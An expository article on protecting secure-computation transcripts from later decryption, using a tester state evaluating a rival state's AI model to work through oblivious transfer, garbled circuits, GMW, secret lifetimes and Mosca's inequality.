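# Long-term confidentiality of secure computation transcripts against future decryption

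## What a secure computation leaves behind and who can record it

Secure computation is a branch of cryptography that lets two or more parties compute a result from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in the early 1980s with the problem of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. It remained mostly theoretical for some twenty years, until working systems appeared in the 2000s. In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) put the gain in speed since 2004 at more than five orders of magnitude. Danish farmers have used secure computation to auction sugar beet contracts, and Boston employers have used it to pool salary data.

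In most of these protocols, the parties send each other encrypted messages. Anyone who stores the messages can keep attacking them for decades, with computers and algorithms that do not exist today. That risk is probably acceptable for a salary survey, but harder to accept when a state wants to test a rival state's AI model.

### The tester and the developer

One state, the tester, holds a secret set of test questions, and another, the developer, holds the model. The developer's secret is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), states might want such a test to check that the other side's progress is slow or that a model has a particular quality. The test should output only a score.

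Both the test questions and the model weights are worth protecting. A developer that sees the questions can train the model on them, even by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers had leaked 4.7 million benchmark items to two OpenAI models by testing them through the usual interfaces. A tester that sees the weights has a copy of the model and could also pick questions to make that particular model fail. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018), an early proposal to compute a score Eval(T, M) without revealing the test T or the model M, already raised this second concern.

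A secure enclave, a chip that encrypts its own memory and signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, can produce the score much faster than secure computation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to run Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions. The protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Two companies may accept that risk, but rival states have less reason to, since the chip maker answers to some government, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. Secure computation removes the need to trust the chip, but it is much slower. Rajore and colleagues measured 12.3 seconds per test item for Llama2-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, against 0.054 seconds in an enclave. Their cryptographic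 method also assumes that both sides know the model's architecture, so only the weights stay secret.

### The trusted referee

Evans and colleagues define security by comparison with an imaginary referee whom everyone trusts. The tester hands the referee its questions, the developer hands over its weights, and the referee runs the model and announces the score. A real protocol is secure if anything a party can achieve by taking part in it, that party could also have achieved with the referee. (The score itself may give something away, and the referee does nothing about that.)

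To prove this, cryptographers look at what one party holds at the end, which they call its view. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, writes it out as a list:

view = (x, r; m₁, …, mₜ)

Here x is the party's own input, r stands for its random choices, and m₁ to mₜ are the messages it received. The proof then consists of a simulator, an algorithm that must produce a fake view from only the party's input and output. If the fake and real views look alike, the party learned nothing from the real messages beyond its output.

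### Who can record

The transcript is the set of all messages exchanged during the run. A recorder is anyone who stores a transcript or a view to attack it later.

The familiar eavesdropper is a third state tapping the cable. "Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available," the US National Security Agency warned in December 2026, in a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems*. The NSA was talking about encrypted traffic in general, but the transcript of a weapons-relevant AI test would be an obvious target. Encrypting the line is a good defense. Evans and colleagues assume secure channels between the parties and don't cover them further. Two states that wanted to shut out a third for good could even send each other disks of random key by courier and use each key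 once.

None of this protects against the other participant. The tester has to remove the line encryption to do its part of the protocol, which leaves the developer's messages protected only by the protocol itself. Unlike an eavesdropper, the tester also knows its own input and random choices, which already let it read some of what it received. Neither participant can check that the other has deleted its copy. Even a participant with no bad intentions is a risk, because someone could break into its storage. Evans and colleagues give this as a realistic reason to guard against parties that follow the rules.

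A party that follows the protocol and then studies its view is called semi-honest, or honest but curious. The review *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) and Lindell both call this attacker "very weak", which is fair if it has only today's computers but much less fair if it can wait thirty years for better ones.

Stronger protocols offer malicious security, which means that a participant gains nothing by breaking the rules during the run. Their checks cannot catch a recorder that follows the protocol, keeps the messages and attacks them years later, when the run is over.

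Enclaves, by contrast, can keep each party from receiving the other's secret, even in encrypted form. In the set-up of Trask and colleagues, the weights and the questions travel over encrypted connections straight into the chip. Anyone who taps those connections, including either party, can still record the encrypted data.

### Computational and statistical security

A security proof must specify which observers cannot tell the fake view from the real one. With computational security, these are all observers with limited computing power (formally, all algorithms whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the keys). This protection lasts only as long as some mathematical problem stays too hard to solve, and nobody has proved that any of the problems in use is hard. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumptions that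 they are hard as stronger variants of P ≠ NP, which is itself unproved.

With statistical security, also called information-theoretic security, the two views look alike even to an observer with unlimited computing power, up to a negligible error. The error is the statistical distance between the real views D₁ and the fakes D₂, summed over every possible view v:

Δ = ½ Σ |Pr[D₁ = v] − Pr[D₂ = v]|

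No observer can tell the two apart with an advantage greater than Δ. A recording of this kind is useless for good, because the secret is not in it. The catch, as Barak and colleagues put it, is that unconditional security rests on conditions in the surroundings, such as a trusted majority among the parties, and a tester and a developer on their own have no majority to trust. (A compromise, everlasting security, assumes limits on the attacker only while the protocol runs.)

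Designers state computational strength in bits. At 128 bits, the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. But this estimate covers only known attacks. Attacks improve while the recording stays the same, so a protocol with 128 bits of security when it runs may have far fewer when the recorder returns to it.

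Evans and colleagues give 128 or 256 bits as usual for the computational parameter κ, and only 40 or 80 for the statistical parameter σ. The smaller σ is less of a concern because it covers attacks that get a single chance during the run, such as guessing a random value before the other party has chosen it. At 40 bits such a guess succeeds about once in a trillion attempts, and someone who recorded the run cannot try again later. The total chance of failure is 2^(−σ) + ν(κ), where ν depends on the attacker's resources. Decades of progress can raise ν but do not change 2^(−σ).

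### Four building blocks

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces. For example, two parties can share the number 5, using remainders after division by 100, if one holds a random number, say 48, and the other holds 57. The sum is 105, which leaves a remainder of 5. Someone who holds only the 57 learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have, because each of the hundred possible secrets fits one value of the missing piece and all those values are equally likely. The parties can add two shared numbers without communicating, since each adds its own pieces. Multiplying is harder because one party's pieces must be multiplied by the other's. The Danish auction ran among three parties partly because a third party allowed its designers to use secret sharing in this unconditional form.

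Oblivious transfer (OT) gives a receiver one of a sender's two messages. The sender does not learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing of the other. Given OT, one can build a secure computation of anything. Lindell works through a version in which each message is one bit:

1. The sender publishes a function that anyone can compute forwards but only the sender, who holds a secret trapdoor, can compute backwards.
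2. For the message it wants, the receiver picks a starting value and runs the function forwards. For the other message it picks an output directly, at random, so that it does not know the starting value. It sends both outputs.
3. The sender runs both backwards, derives a masking bit from each starting value, and sends back its two messages, each under its own mask.
4. The receiver knows one of the starting values, so it can remove one mask.

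The sender's recording of this exchange will never reveal which message the receiver wanted, because the two numbers in it follow almost exactly the same distribution either way. The receiver's recording still contains the unwanted message under its mask, and the receiver can read it if anyone learns to run the function backwards. A receiver that cheated in step 2 by running the function forwards both times could read both messages immediately. Malicious security prevents this kind of cheating. Public-key steps like these are slow, so large protocols make a few base OTs this way and extend them into millions with fast symmetric cryptography, a technique called OT extension.

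A garbled circuit is an encrypted version of a whole computation. For an AND gate, which multiplies two bits, one party, the garbler, picks two random keys for each wire, one for 0 and one for 1. It writes a table with a row for each of the four input combinations. Each row contains the correct output key, encrypted under the two matching input keys, so three rows contain the key for 0 and one contains the key for 1. The garbler shuffles the rows and sends them to the other party, the evaluator, along with the key for the garbler's input. The evaluator gets the key for its own input by OT and can then open exactly one row. That row contains another random key, which the evaluator uses at the next gate without knowing whether it means 0 or 1. The three rows the evaluator could not open stay in its view.

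With homomorphic encryption, one party computes on data that it cannot read. Suppose the tester encrypts the number 5 and sends it to the developer, whose weight is 7. The developer multiplies the encrypted number by 7, subtracts a random number, say 15, and sends the result back. The tester decrypts it and gets 20. Neither party learns that the product is 35, but their shares, 20 and 15, add up to it. The developer is left with a recording of the tester's encrypted input. In 2009, Craig Gentry used lattices to build the first homomorphic encryption scheme that allows any computation.

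### One multiplication, then a whole model

Three OTs can produce the same product. In binary, 5 is 101, so 5 × 7 is 7 + 0 + 28. For each binary digit of the tester's 5, the developer picks a random number and offers two messages. The first is the random number alone, and the second is the random number plus the weight times the digit's place value. The tester uses the digit to choose, receiving the first message if it is 0 and the second if it is 1.

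| Place value | Tester's digit | Message for 0 | Message for 1 | Tester receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 62 | 62 + 7 = 69 | 69 |
| 2 | 0 | 35 | 35 + 14 = 49 | 35 |
| 4 | 1 | 88 | 88 + 28 = 116, leaving 16 | 16 |

The tester adds up the numbers it received and gets 69 + 35 + 16 = 120, which leaves 20. The developer adds up its random numbers and takes the negative, −185, which leaves 15. The two shares add up to 35.

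If the tester ever decrypts the message it did not choose in the first row, it can subtract 62 from 69 to get the weight, so breaking one OT is enough. If the developer ever finds out which messages the tester chose, it can read off the input as 1, 0, 1. With Lindell's OT, the developer can never learn those choices.

The language model Llama2-7B uses nearly all of its seven billion weights once for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes, so a test item of 100 tokens takes around 700 billion multiplications. Rajore and colleagues put the traffic for all 5,153 items of their test at about 199,000 gigabytes, or 38.6 gigabytes per item, which is less than half a bit per multiplication. Their system evidently uses one message for many products at once, rather than running a few OTs for each product.

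The 199,000 gigabytes would fit on seven 30-terabyte hard drives. The tester's 5 belongs to a single question, but the weights are used repeatedly. In a protocol like the toy one above, with fresh random numbers for every product, a given weight would go through about half a million separate multiplications in a test of this size, and the recorder would need to break only one of them to learn that weight.

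## Deciding how long each secret must last

An attacker benefits from storing a transcript for decades only if its secrets are still worth reading once it can be decrypted. A protocol designer therefore starts by listing every secret in the computation and deciding how long each must stay confidential. For a test of a language model, the secrets are the test questions, the answer key, the weights, the architecture (such as the number and width of the model's layers) and the intermediate values passed between layers as the model runs. Some of these lose their value within a couple of years, while others may still be dangerous to reveal after the people who wrote them have died.

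### The developer's secrets

Model weights lose commercial value quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $6 in two years. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new (75-fold a year), and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

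These prices are for running models, not for stolen weights, but a thief cannot earn much from a model when an equally good one is nearly free. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Weights probably keep their commercial value for no more than three years.

A rival can also learn something about the developer's training methods by analyzing the weights and comparing them with its own model's. If the developer still uses those methods in later models, ten years is a safer figure.

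Hazardous knowledge can stay dangerous much longer. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious will still be able to in 2050, however cheap it has become to run. For a commercial model this may not matter by then, because public models may contain the same knowledge. It matters a lot for a model that a state trained on its own weapons data, because public models have no obvious way to acquire that knowledge.

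With the method of Rajore and colleagues, the tester knows the architecture from the start, so it can remain secret only from third states.

### The tester's secrets

Most test questions need to stay secret only while the test is in use, plus a margin of a year or two. Once the tester has retired a maths question, nobody gains anything by training on it. A question built around an unpatched software flaw is sensitive until the software's owners fix the flaw, and that date may not be known in advance.

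Some tests of AI models will be state secrets from the start. A US executive order of June 2026 directs agencies to build "a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

Questions about weapons must stay secret longest. To find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the tester has to ask it fairly expert questions about building one. The answer key is often more sensitive than the questions, because many people could ask which of four methods works but few know the answer. The questions also reveal what the tester's experts know and what worries them.

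### Classification rules as a yardstick

Governments already have to decide how long secrets should last. In the US, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 (reproduced on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page) requires an official who classifies information to name a date or event when its secrecy will end. If the official cannot determine an earlier date, the default is 10 years, which the official can extend to 25.

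Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies can ask to withhold nine kinds of information for longer, including anything that would help someone make or use weapons of mass destruction. Most of this information is declassified after 50 years. Key design concepts of such weapons can stay secret for 75 years, or longer if a government panel agrees. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* still lists the 25-year rule and the 75-year limit for design concepts.

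Nuclear weapons information comes under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which is the legal basis for a separate category called Restricted Data (Energy Department, Federal Register, 2018). No date or event automatically declassifies Restricted Data, so it stays classified until an authorized person decides otherwise.

The yardstick is rough. The order tells officials to release information as soon as it no longer needs protection, so for most secrets 25 years is a ceiling, not an estimate of how long the danger lasts. A rival state will also have rules of its own. But two of the order's lesser provisions carry over well to secure computation:

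- Officials may classify a collection of harmless items if the collection reveals something that the items do not. A test suite can be like that. One question about fermentation gives away little, while two hundred questions may show which route to a weapon the tester considers most likely.
- A document that draws on several classified sources keeps the longest of their classification periods. By the same logic, a run that includes one question on nuclear weapon design needs protection with no end date, at least for the messages that carry that question.

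Intermediate values need to stay secret for as long as the questions or the weights, whichever is longer, because they can reveal both. The numbers entering the first layer stand for the words of the question. Inside each layer, the model multiplies lists of numbers by grids of weights. In Llama2-7B, such a list has 4,096 numbers. A recorder who knew a grid's inputs and outputs for 4,096 sufficiently different tokens could find its weights by solving simultaneous equations. Forty-one questions of 100 tokens would supply enough tokens.

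### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem of timing into one line, which Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, state as

x + y > z

In the inequality x + y > z, x is how long the secret must last, y is how long it takes to replace the vulnerable system, and z is the time until someone can break that system. If the inequality holds, anyone who records the transcripts will be able to read secrets that still matter.

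Suppose two states begin a series of tests today, using a protocol they will retire after 3 years. The secrets must last 25 years, and a break comes in year 8. The last run takes place in year 3, so its secrets must hold until year 28. Anyone who recorded that run can read them from year 8, so they are exposed for 28 − 8 = 20 years. In general, if secrets must last x years, the protocol is retired after y years, and a break comes in year z, the secrets of the last run are exposed for x + y − z years, if that number is positive.

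The table applies this to the secrets above, with the same y = 3 and z = 8. The lifetimes in the first three rows are judgement calls.

| Secret | Must last (x) | x + 3 − 8 | Last run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths or coding questions | 2 years | −3 | Safe, with 3 years to spare |
| Commercial value of weights | 3 years | −2 | Safe, with 2 years to spare |
| Training methods | 10 years | 5 | Open for 5 years |
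| Weapons questions and answers | 25 years | 20 | Open for 20 years |
| Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction | 75 years | 70 | Open for 70 years |
| Nuclear Restricted Data | No end date | No limit | Open until someone declassifies it |

Replacing the protocol faster hardly helps the long-lived secrets. If the two states ran a single test today and never used the protocol again, Mosca's y would be zero and the 25-year secrets would still be exposed for 17 years. Their protection depends on the protocol in use on the first day. The value of y matters more to organizations that cannot switch quickly. Blanco-Romero and colleagues note that replacing the cryptography in a complex infrastructure can take more than a decade, and the NSA's timetable for US national security systems runs to 2035. Two states that had agreed on a test protocol by treaty might not be much faster, since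 both would have to check and approve any new version.

The safety of the short-lived secrets depends more on z, which nobody knows. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite expert surveys that expect a quantum computer able to break today's public-key encryption to arrive between 2030 and 2040. If z is 4 instead of 8, someone who recorded the transcript could use the last run's weights for two years while they still had commercial value. A cautious designer would base z on the earliest plausible date rather than the most likely one, partly because whoever achieves the break may keep quiet about it.

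### Why upgrades come too late

When a cipher weakens, the owner of an archive can decrypt the files and re-encrypt them with a stronger one, but this is slow. Smith, Tabassum and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard*, calculate that just reading the 80-petabyte archive at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, would take 6.75 months. Re-encryption also can't protect copies that others already have, and in secure computation the protocol gives the other participant a copy.

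The Venona project is the best-known example. In February 1943, US Army codebreakers began studying stored copies of encrypted Soviet telegrams that they could not yet read. The Soviet services used one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that give perfect secrecy if nobody uses a sheet twice. But in early 1942 the Soviet manufacturer had printed some 35,000 pages in duplicate, and different offices used the same pages. The codebreakers found the repetitions and read their first important messages in 1946. In 1949, wartime telegrams helped them identify the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy in the atomic bomb project.

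The last duplicate pages went out of use by 1948, but American analysts kept working on the old telegrams until 1980, and the US government published the results only in 1995. The analysts read at least part of some 3,000 messages. They could do so because of an error in producing the one-time pads, although the mathematics of the pad was sound. Even a protocol with statistical security can therefore lose its secrets to a mistake that the recorder finds later.

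### What a recording costs

Blanco-Romero and colleagues estimated the cost of storing intercepted internet traffic. Their upper bound is a cloud price of $12.16 per terabyte per year, which includes staff, electricity and backup copies. A state with its own tape library would make a one-time payment of about $5.25 per terabyte for tapes that last more than 50 years. Encrypted data looks random and does not compress, so whoever records it has to store it at full size.

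At these prices, the transcript of the Llama2-7B test that Rajore and colleagues ran would cost very little to keep.

| What the recorder keeps | Size | Cloud, per year | Cloud, 25 years | Tape, once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test item | 38.6 GB | $0.47 | $12 | $0.20 |
| The whole test | 199 TB | $2,420 | $60,500 | $1,045 |

The 25-year figures assume that cloud prices stay constant. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of weights, a test of a model a hundred times larger would need about $104,000 of tape, which a state could easily afford.

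These sums leave out the cost of tapping the traffic, which Blanco-Romero and colleagues describe as a substantial investment. A participant avoids that cost because the other side sends it the messages. Padding the transcript with meaningless data would not help much. Doubling its size would cost the recorder about $1,000 more in tape, while the tester and the developer would have to exchange another 199 terabytes in a protocol that is already slow. The designer may as well assume that someone will keep the whole transcript.

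### An escrow for treaty declarations

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a scheme in which one state gives a rival a protected form of its secrets. The main case is North Korea. The United States wants a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites before it makes concessions, but North Korea fears that the list would serve as a target map if the talks collapsed.

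The scheme relies on a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. It works as follows:

1. North Korea lays a grid of 151,200 points over its territory and writes an entry for each point, which either describes a site or states that there is none. It adds a random number to each entry. Without that, anyone could hash likely descriptions and look for a match.
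2. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those in pairs, until one top hash remains. It hands over only this top hash, which is 256 or 512 bits long and fits on a piece of paper.
3. When the talks reach a given site, North Korea reveals that entry and the few hashes that connect it to the top. The Americans recompute the top hash to check that the entry was in the original list, and then inspect the site. They learn nothing about the other entries.
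4. If the Americans suspect a site that North Korea has not revealed, they can name its coordinates, and North Korea has to show whether the list includes it.

Most of the secrets in such an escrow would need to last only until the next inspection. But if the talks broke down after the third site, the remaining locations would have to stay secret for as long as the sites were in use. Secrets in an AI testing agreement might also need to last longer if the agreement collapsed, so it would be unwise to assume it will survive when setting their lifetimes.

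Philippe and colleagues also consider what happens if the hash function fails later. Of the two kinds of attack they distinguish, they consider a collision attack the more typical. It finds two messages with the same hash, which could let North Korea swap one declaration for another. SHA-1, an older standard, failed this way after years of warnings. The researchers suggest combining several hash functions, so that the escrow stays secure as long as one of them does, and making a new commitment if doubts arise.

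A preimage attack finds a message that matches a given hash, and Philippe and colleagues accept that this would expose the secrets. It might not expose the right ones, though, because if the random numbers are long enough, every possible description of a site matches the hash. They know of no successful preimage attack on the hash functions that the US standards agency recommends. If someone found one, a new commitment would not protect the locations, because the Americans would still have the old hash.

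## Tracing which messages would give a secret away

Once the designer has decided how long each secret must stay confidential, they can go through the transcript and work out what someone who recorded it would learn from each message if one assumption failed. In a two-party protocol, a single failure usually exposes one party's secret completely and leaves the other's protected, and a small change to the protocol can change whose secret is exposed.

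### Diffie-Hellman oblivious transfer

In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two people can agree on a secret key over an open line. Their method raises a fixed number g to a secret power a and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. This is easy to compute, but finding a from the result, gᵃ, is the discrete logarithm problem, which takes far too long on today's computers at the sizes used in practice. Current systems mostly use points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders, but the logic is the same.

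Chou and Orlandi (2015), in *The Simplest Protocol for Oblivious Transfer*, turned this into an OT:

1. The sender picks a random a and publishes A = gᵃ.
2. The receiver picks a random b. To get message 0 it replies with B = gᵇ, and to get message 1 it replies with B = A·gᵇ.
3. The sender computes two keys by hashing Bᵃ and (B/A)ᵃ. It encrypts message 0 under the key from Bᵃ and message 1 under the key from (B/A)ᵃ, and sends both.
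4. The receiver hashes Aᵇ, which gives the key to the message it chose.

As a small example, suppose g = 2 and we keep only remainders after division by 23. The sender picks a = 3, so A = 2³ = 8. The receiver wants message 1 and picks b = 4, so it replies with 8 × 2⁴ = 128, which leaves 13. For message 0, the sender computes 13³, which leaves 12. For message 1, it needs 13/8, which is 16 here because 8 × 16 leaves 13, and 16³ leaves 2. The receiver computes 8⁴, which also leaves 2. This matches the sender's value for message 1, so the receiver can open that message.

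The sender sees only the number 13, which could be 2⁷ from a receiver that wants message 0 or 8 × 2⁴ from a receiver that wants message 1. For any reply, exactly one value of b fits each choice, and the receiver picks b at random, so the two explanations are equally likely. Even a sender that could compute every logarithm would learn only that b was either 7 or 4.

The sender's messages have no such protection. The receiver holds A = 8 and both encrypted messages. If the receiver ever works out that 8 is 2³, it can repeat the sender's calculation and decrypt both.

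*Tighter Concrete Security for the Simplest OT*, by Haitner and Segev, analyzes a version in which a single A serves a whole batch of transfers, so anyone who computes the logarithm of A can open all of them. In every pair, the two numbers that the sender hashes differ by the same factor, g^(a²), and a receiver that found that factor could open every message it did not choose, even without knowing a. In the example, the factor is 2⁹, which leaves 6, and 12 = 2 × 6.

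Haitner and Segev also prove that in a 256-bit group, an attacker who takes t steps succeeds at this with probability at most about t/2¹²⁸, so 2⁸⁰ steps would give a chance of at most about 2⁻⁴⁸. The bound assumes that the best attack is one that works in any group, but a large quantum computer could run a much better one.

Chou and Orlandi claimed that the protocol stays secure when it runs alongside any other protocols, but Genç, Iovino and Rial (2017), in *"The Simplest Protocol for Oblivious Transfer" Revisited*, found a flaw in the proof for a dishonest sender. The flaw does not help a recorder. Haitner and Segev complete their own proof by adding a step in which each party proves that it knows the secret numbers behind its messages. Standard proofs of knowledge reveal nothing about the receiver's choice, and A still determines a.

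### From 128 transfers to a billion

Slides from Bar-Ilan University show why large protocols extend their OTs. One protocol for finding the common entries of two secret lists of 65,536 items needs about 2³⁰ OTs (roughly a billion). At 350 OTs per second, the speed of an older method, these would take more than a month. At the 10,000 per second that the slides tentatively give for Chou and Orlandi's protocol, they would still take about 30 hours.

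The usual method of extension comes from Ishai, Kilian and colleagues, in *Extending Oblivious Transfers Efficiently*, and it relies on XOR, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Suppose the receiver wants a billion transfers and writes its billion choices as a string r. The method then works like this:

1. The receiver prepares 128 pairs of strings, each a billion bits long. In each pair, one string is a random t and the other is t ⊕ r.
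2. The parties run 128 base OTs with their roles reversed. The receiver offers the pairs, and the sender takes one string from each, using 128 random bits of its own, s, as its choices.
3. The sender lines up its 128 strings as columns and reads across. Row j is a block of 128 bits. If the receiver's choice in transfer j is 0, this block equals the receiver's own row of t bits. If the choice is 1, it equals that row ⊕ s.
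4. The sender masks message 0 of transfer j with a hash of its row, and message 1 with a hash of its row ⊕ s. The receiver hashes its own row, which gives the mask of the message it chose.

The sender received and recorded one string from each pair, and each of these strings looks random. If the sender ever sees both strings of any one pair, it can XOR them to get r. For example, if r starts 1011 and t starts 0110, the two strings start 0110 and 1101, and 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011.

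When Chou and Orlandi's protocol is the base OT, the extension receiver acts as the base sender and so publishes A. The extension sender can keep A, find its logarithm years later, open all 128 pairs and read the receiver's billion choices. In a plain Diffie-Hellman OT, by contrast, a logarithm exposes the sender's messages but never the receiver's choices. A fresh A for each base OT would not help, because opening any one pair reveals all the choices.

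Ishai and colleagues prove that the receiver's choices are perfectly private, but their proof assumes ideal base OTs that deliver the long strings directly. In practice, the base OTs carry short random seeds to save traffic, and a generator stretches these seeds into masks for the long strings. The privacy of the choices then also depends on the generator, and someone who recorded the transcript could attack it by searching for a seed, which takes around 2¹²⁸ tries.

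The extension sender's messages are better protected. The receiver knows its own rows, so it needs only s to unmask the rest. It cannot get s from the base OTs, because s was the string of choices there and Chou and Orlandi's protocol hides those perfectly, so it can only guess. Ishai and colleagues show that, if the hash function behaves like a random function, t evaluations of it give an advantage of at most (t + 1)/2¹²⁸.

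### Garbled circuits

In the OTs of a garbled circuit, the garbler is the sender and the evaluator is the receiver, whose choices are the bits of its input. With OT extension, a garbler that records the run and later finds one discrete logarithm therefore recovers the evaluator's whole input. The developer can eventually read the test suite if the tester evaluates the circuit, and the tester can eventually read the weights if the developer evaluates it.

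In the half-gates scheme, the confidentiality of the garbler's input depends instead on a secret offset, which is the same for every wire and is the difference between the wire's two keys. *Better Concrete Security for Half-Gates Garbling (in the Multi-Instance Setting)*, by Guo, Katz and colleagues, describes this scheme as the most efficient known when the paper was written. The evaluator holds one key per wire. If it learned the offset, it could compute the other key on every wire and run each AND gate on all four combinations of input keys. Three of the four give the same output key, which must be the key for 0. Working through the circuit this way, it could tell which keys mean 0 and which mean 1, including the keys it received for the garbler's input.

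With a 128-bit offset and an ideal hash function, finding the offset takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. Many real implementations were weaker because, for speed, they built the hash function from the AES cipher with one fixed key. Guo and colleagues found an attack on them that takes only about 2¹²⁸/C operations, where C is the number of AND gates. For each garbled gate, the evaluator can calculate a value that, half the time, is the hash of its own key shifted by the offset. It collects these values from all the gates, hashes random guesses, and compares each result with the whole collection. A match reveals the offset, and a guess is about a billion times likelier to match with a billion gates than with one.

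Some libraries still used 80-bit keys, and Guo and colleagues estimated that breaking a run of a billion gates with such keys would take 267 machine-months and cost about $3,500 on Google's cloud. At 128 bits, the same attack would take about 2⁹⁸ operations and cost around 10¹⁸ dollars at the same prices, which no state can pay. The attack takes fewer operations as the circuit grows, falling to about 2⁸⁸ for a run of 2⁴⁰ gates, whose tables would fill 35 terabytes.

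The researchers' repair gives AES a new key for each gate and starts the gate numbering at a random point in each circuit, so the security of one circuit no longer depends on its size. Their proof treats AES as an ideal cipher. Acharya, Azari and colleagues (2025) set out to remove that assumption in *Securely instantiating 'Half Gates' garbling in the standard model*. The Obliv-C library moved from 80-bit to 128-bit keys because of the attack, but anyone who had recorded its earlier runs could still attack them.

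The offset also appears in the OTs. Garbling needs pairs of keys that differ by a fixed secret string, and o1Labs' *OT Extension* describes correlated OT, a variant that produces such pairs. In the scheme of Ishai and colleagues, the sender's row and its row ⊕ s form such a pair, so the garbler can use s as the offset. The garbler's protection against the evaluator then depends partly on how well the base OTs hide their receiver's choices.

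### Who should garble

An attacker can recover the evaluator's input by computing one discrete logarithm, but recovering the garbler's takes a 128-bit search, so the party whose secret must last longer should garble. If the tester's weapons questions must stay secret for 25 years and the developer's weights for only three, the tester should be the garbler. If the weights contain a state's weapons knowledge and the questions are school mathematics, the developer should be. If both secrets must last for decades, choosing roles is not enough to protect them both.

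The parties can also skip OT extension and run a public-key OT for each bit of the evaluator's input. The garbler can then never learn the evaluator's input, but an evaluator that finds the logarithm gets both keys for one of its own input wires, XORs them to get the offset, and reads the garbler's input.

Whether this is practical depends on who evaluates. Llama2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token takes 15 bits. The 5,153 test items that Rajore and colleagues used, at 100 tokens each, would come to about 7.7 million bits, or 13 minutes of OTs at 10,000 per second. Seven billion 16-bit weights would take about 130 days at the same rate. A tester that evaluates can therefore protect its questions permanently with a modest amount of computation, but the secrecy of the weights still depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

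### The secret-sharing protocol

In 1987, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a protocol, known as GMW, that works on secret shares instead of garbled tables. Each bit in the computation is the XOR of the two parties' shares, so XOR gates need no communication. AND gates need OT, and *Lecture 4* (Katz, Wang and Tsimos, 2021) uses a version in which the receiver picks one of four messages.

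Suppose the shared bits are x = 1 and y = 1. The developer holds the shares 0 and 1, and the tester holds 1 and 0. The developer picks a random mask bit, say 1, and prepares an answer for each pair of shares the tester might hold:

| Tester's shares of x and y | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tester chooses the message for (1, 0) and gets 0. The developer then XORs its mask with the product of its own two shares and gets 1. The tester XORs the message it received with the product of its own two shares and gets 0. Since 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, the two results combine to the correct value of x AND y.

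If the OT is ideal, the tester learns one bit at this gate, and the developer's random mask makes that bit uniformly random. A simulator can therefore fake the tester's view by flipping a coin, as in the proof in Bar-Ilan University's *Secure Computation and Efficiency* (2015). The fake view has exactly the same distribution as the real one, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't tell them apart. *Theory GMW* in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a machine-checked version of the proof for the gates, also assumes that the OT is secure. Heath (2025) points out in *Protocol Composition; The p-Party GMW Protocol* that this perfect security is lost when the parties use a real OT with computational security.

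The example shows that the secrecy of x and y depends on that OT. A tester that opened all four messages would see 1, 1, 0, 0. The message for (0, 0) is the mask. XORing it with the message for (0, 1) gives the developer's share of x, and XORing it with the message for (1, 0) gives the developer's share of y. A developer that learned the tester's choice would have the tester's two shares. In either case, that party could combine the other's shares with its own to get x and y.

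With OT extension, an extension sender who computes one logarithm learns the other party's choices at every AND gate, and so every value that passes through an AND gate. The extension receiver has to do the 128-bit search for s. The rule for choosing roles is therefore the same as for garbling, with the extension sender in the garbler's place.

GMW implementations can easily break that rule by accident. In the method Heath teaches, each AND gate needs two ordinary OTs. If the parties run one in each direction to share the work, each is the extension sender for half of the OTs. Both could then use a logarithm to read one of the two input bits of every AND gate.

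### Homomorphic encryption

Most systems for running a language model on private data combine these methods. They usually use homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and OT for comparisons and other nonlinear steps, as *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) describes.

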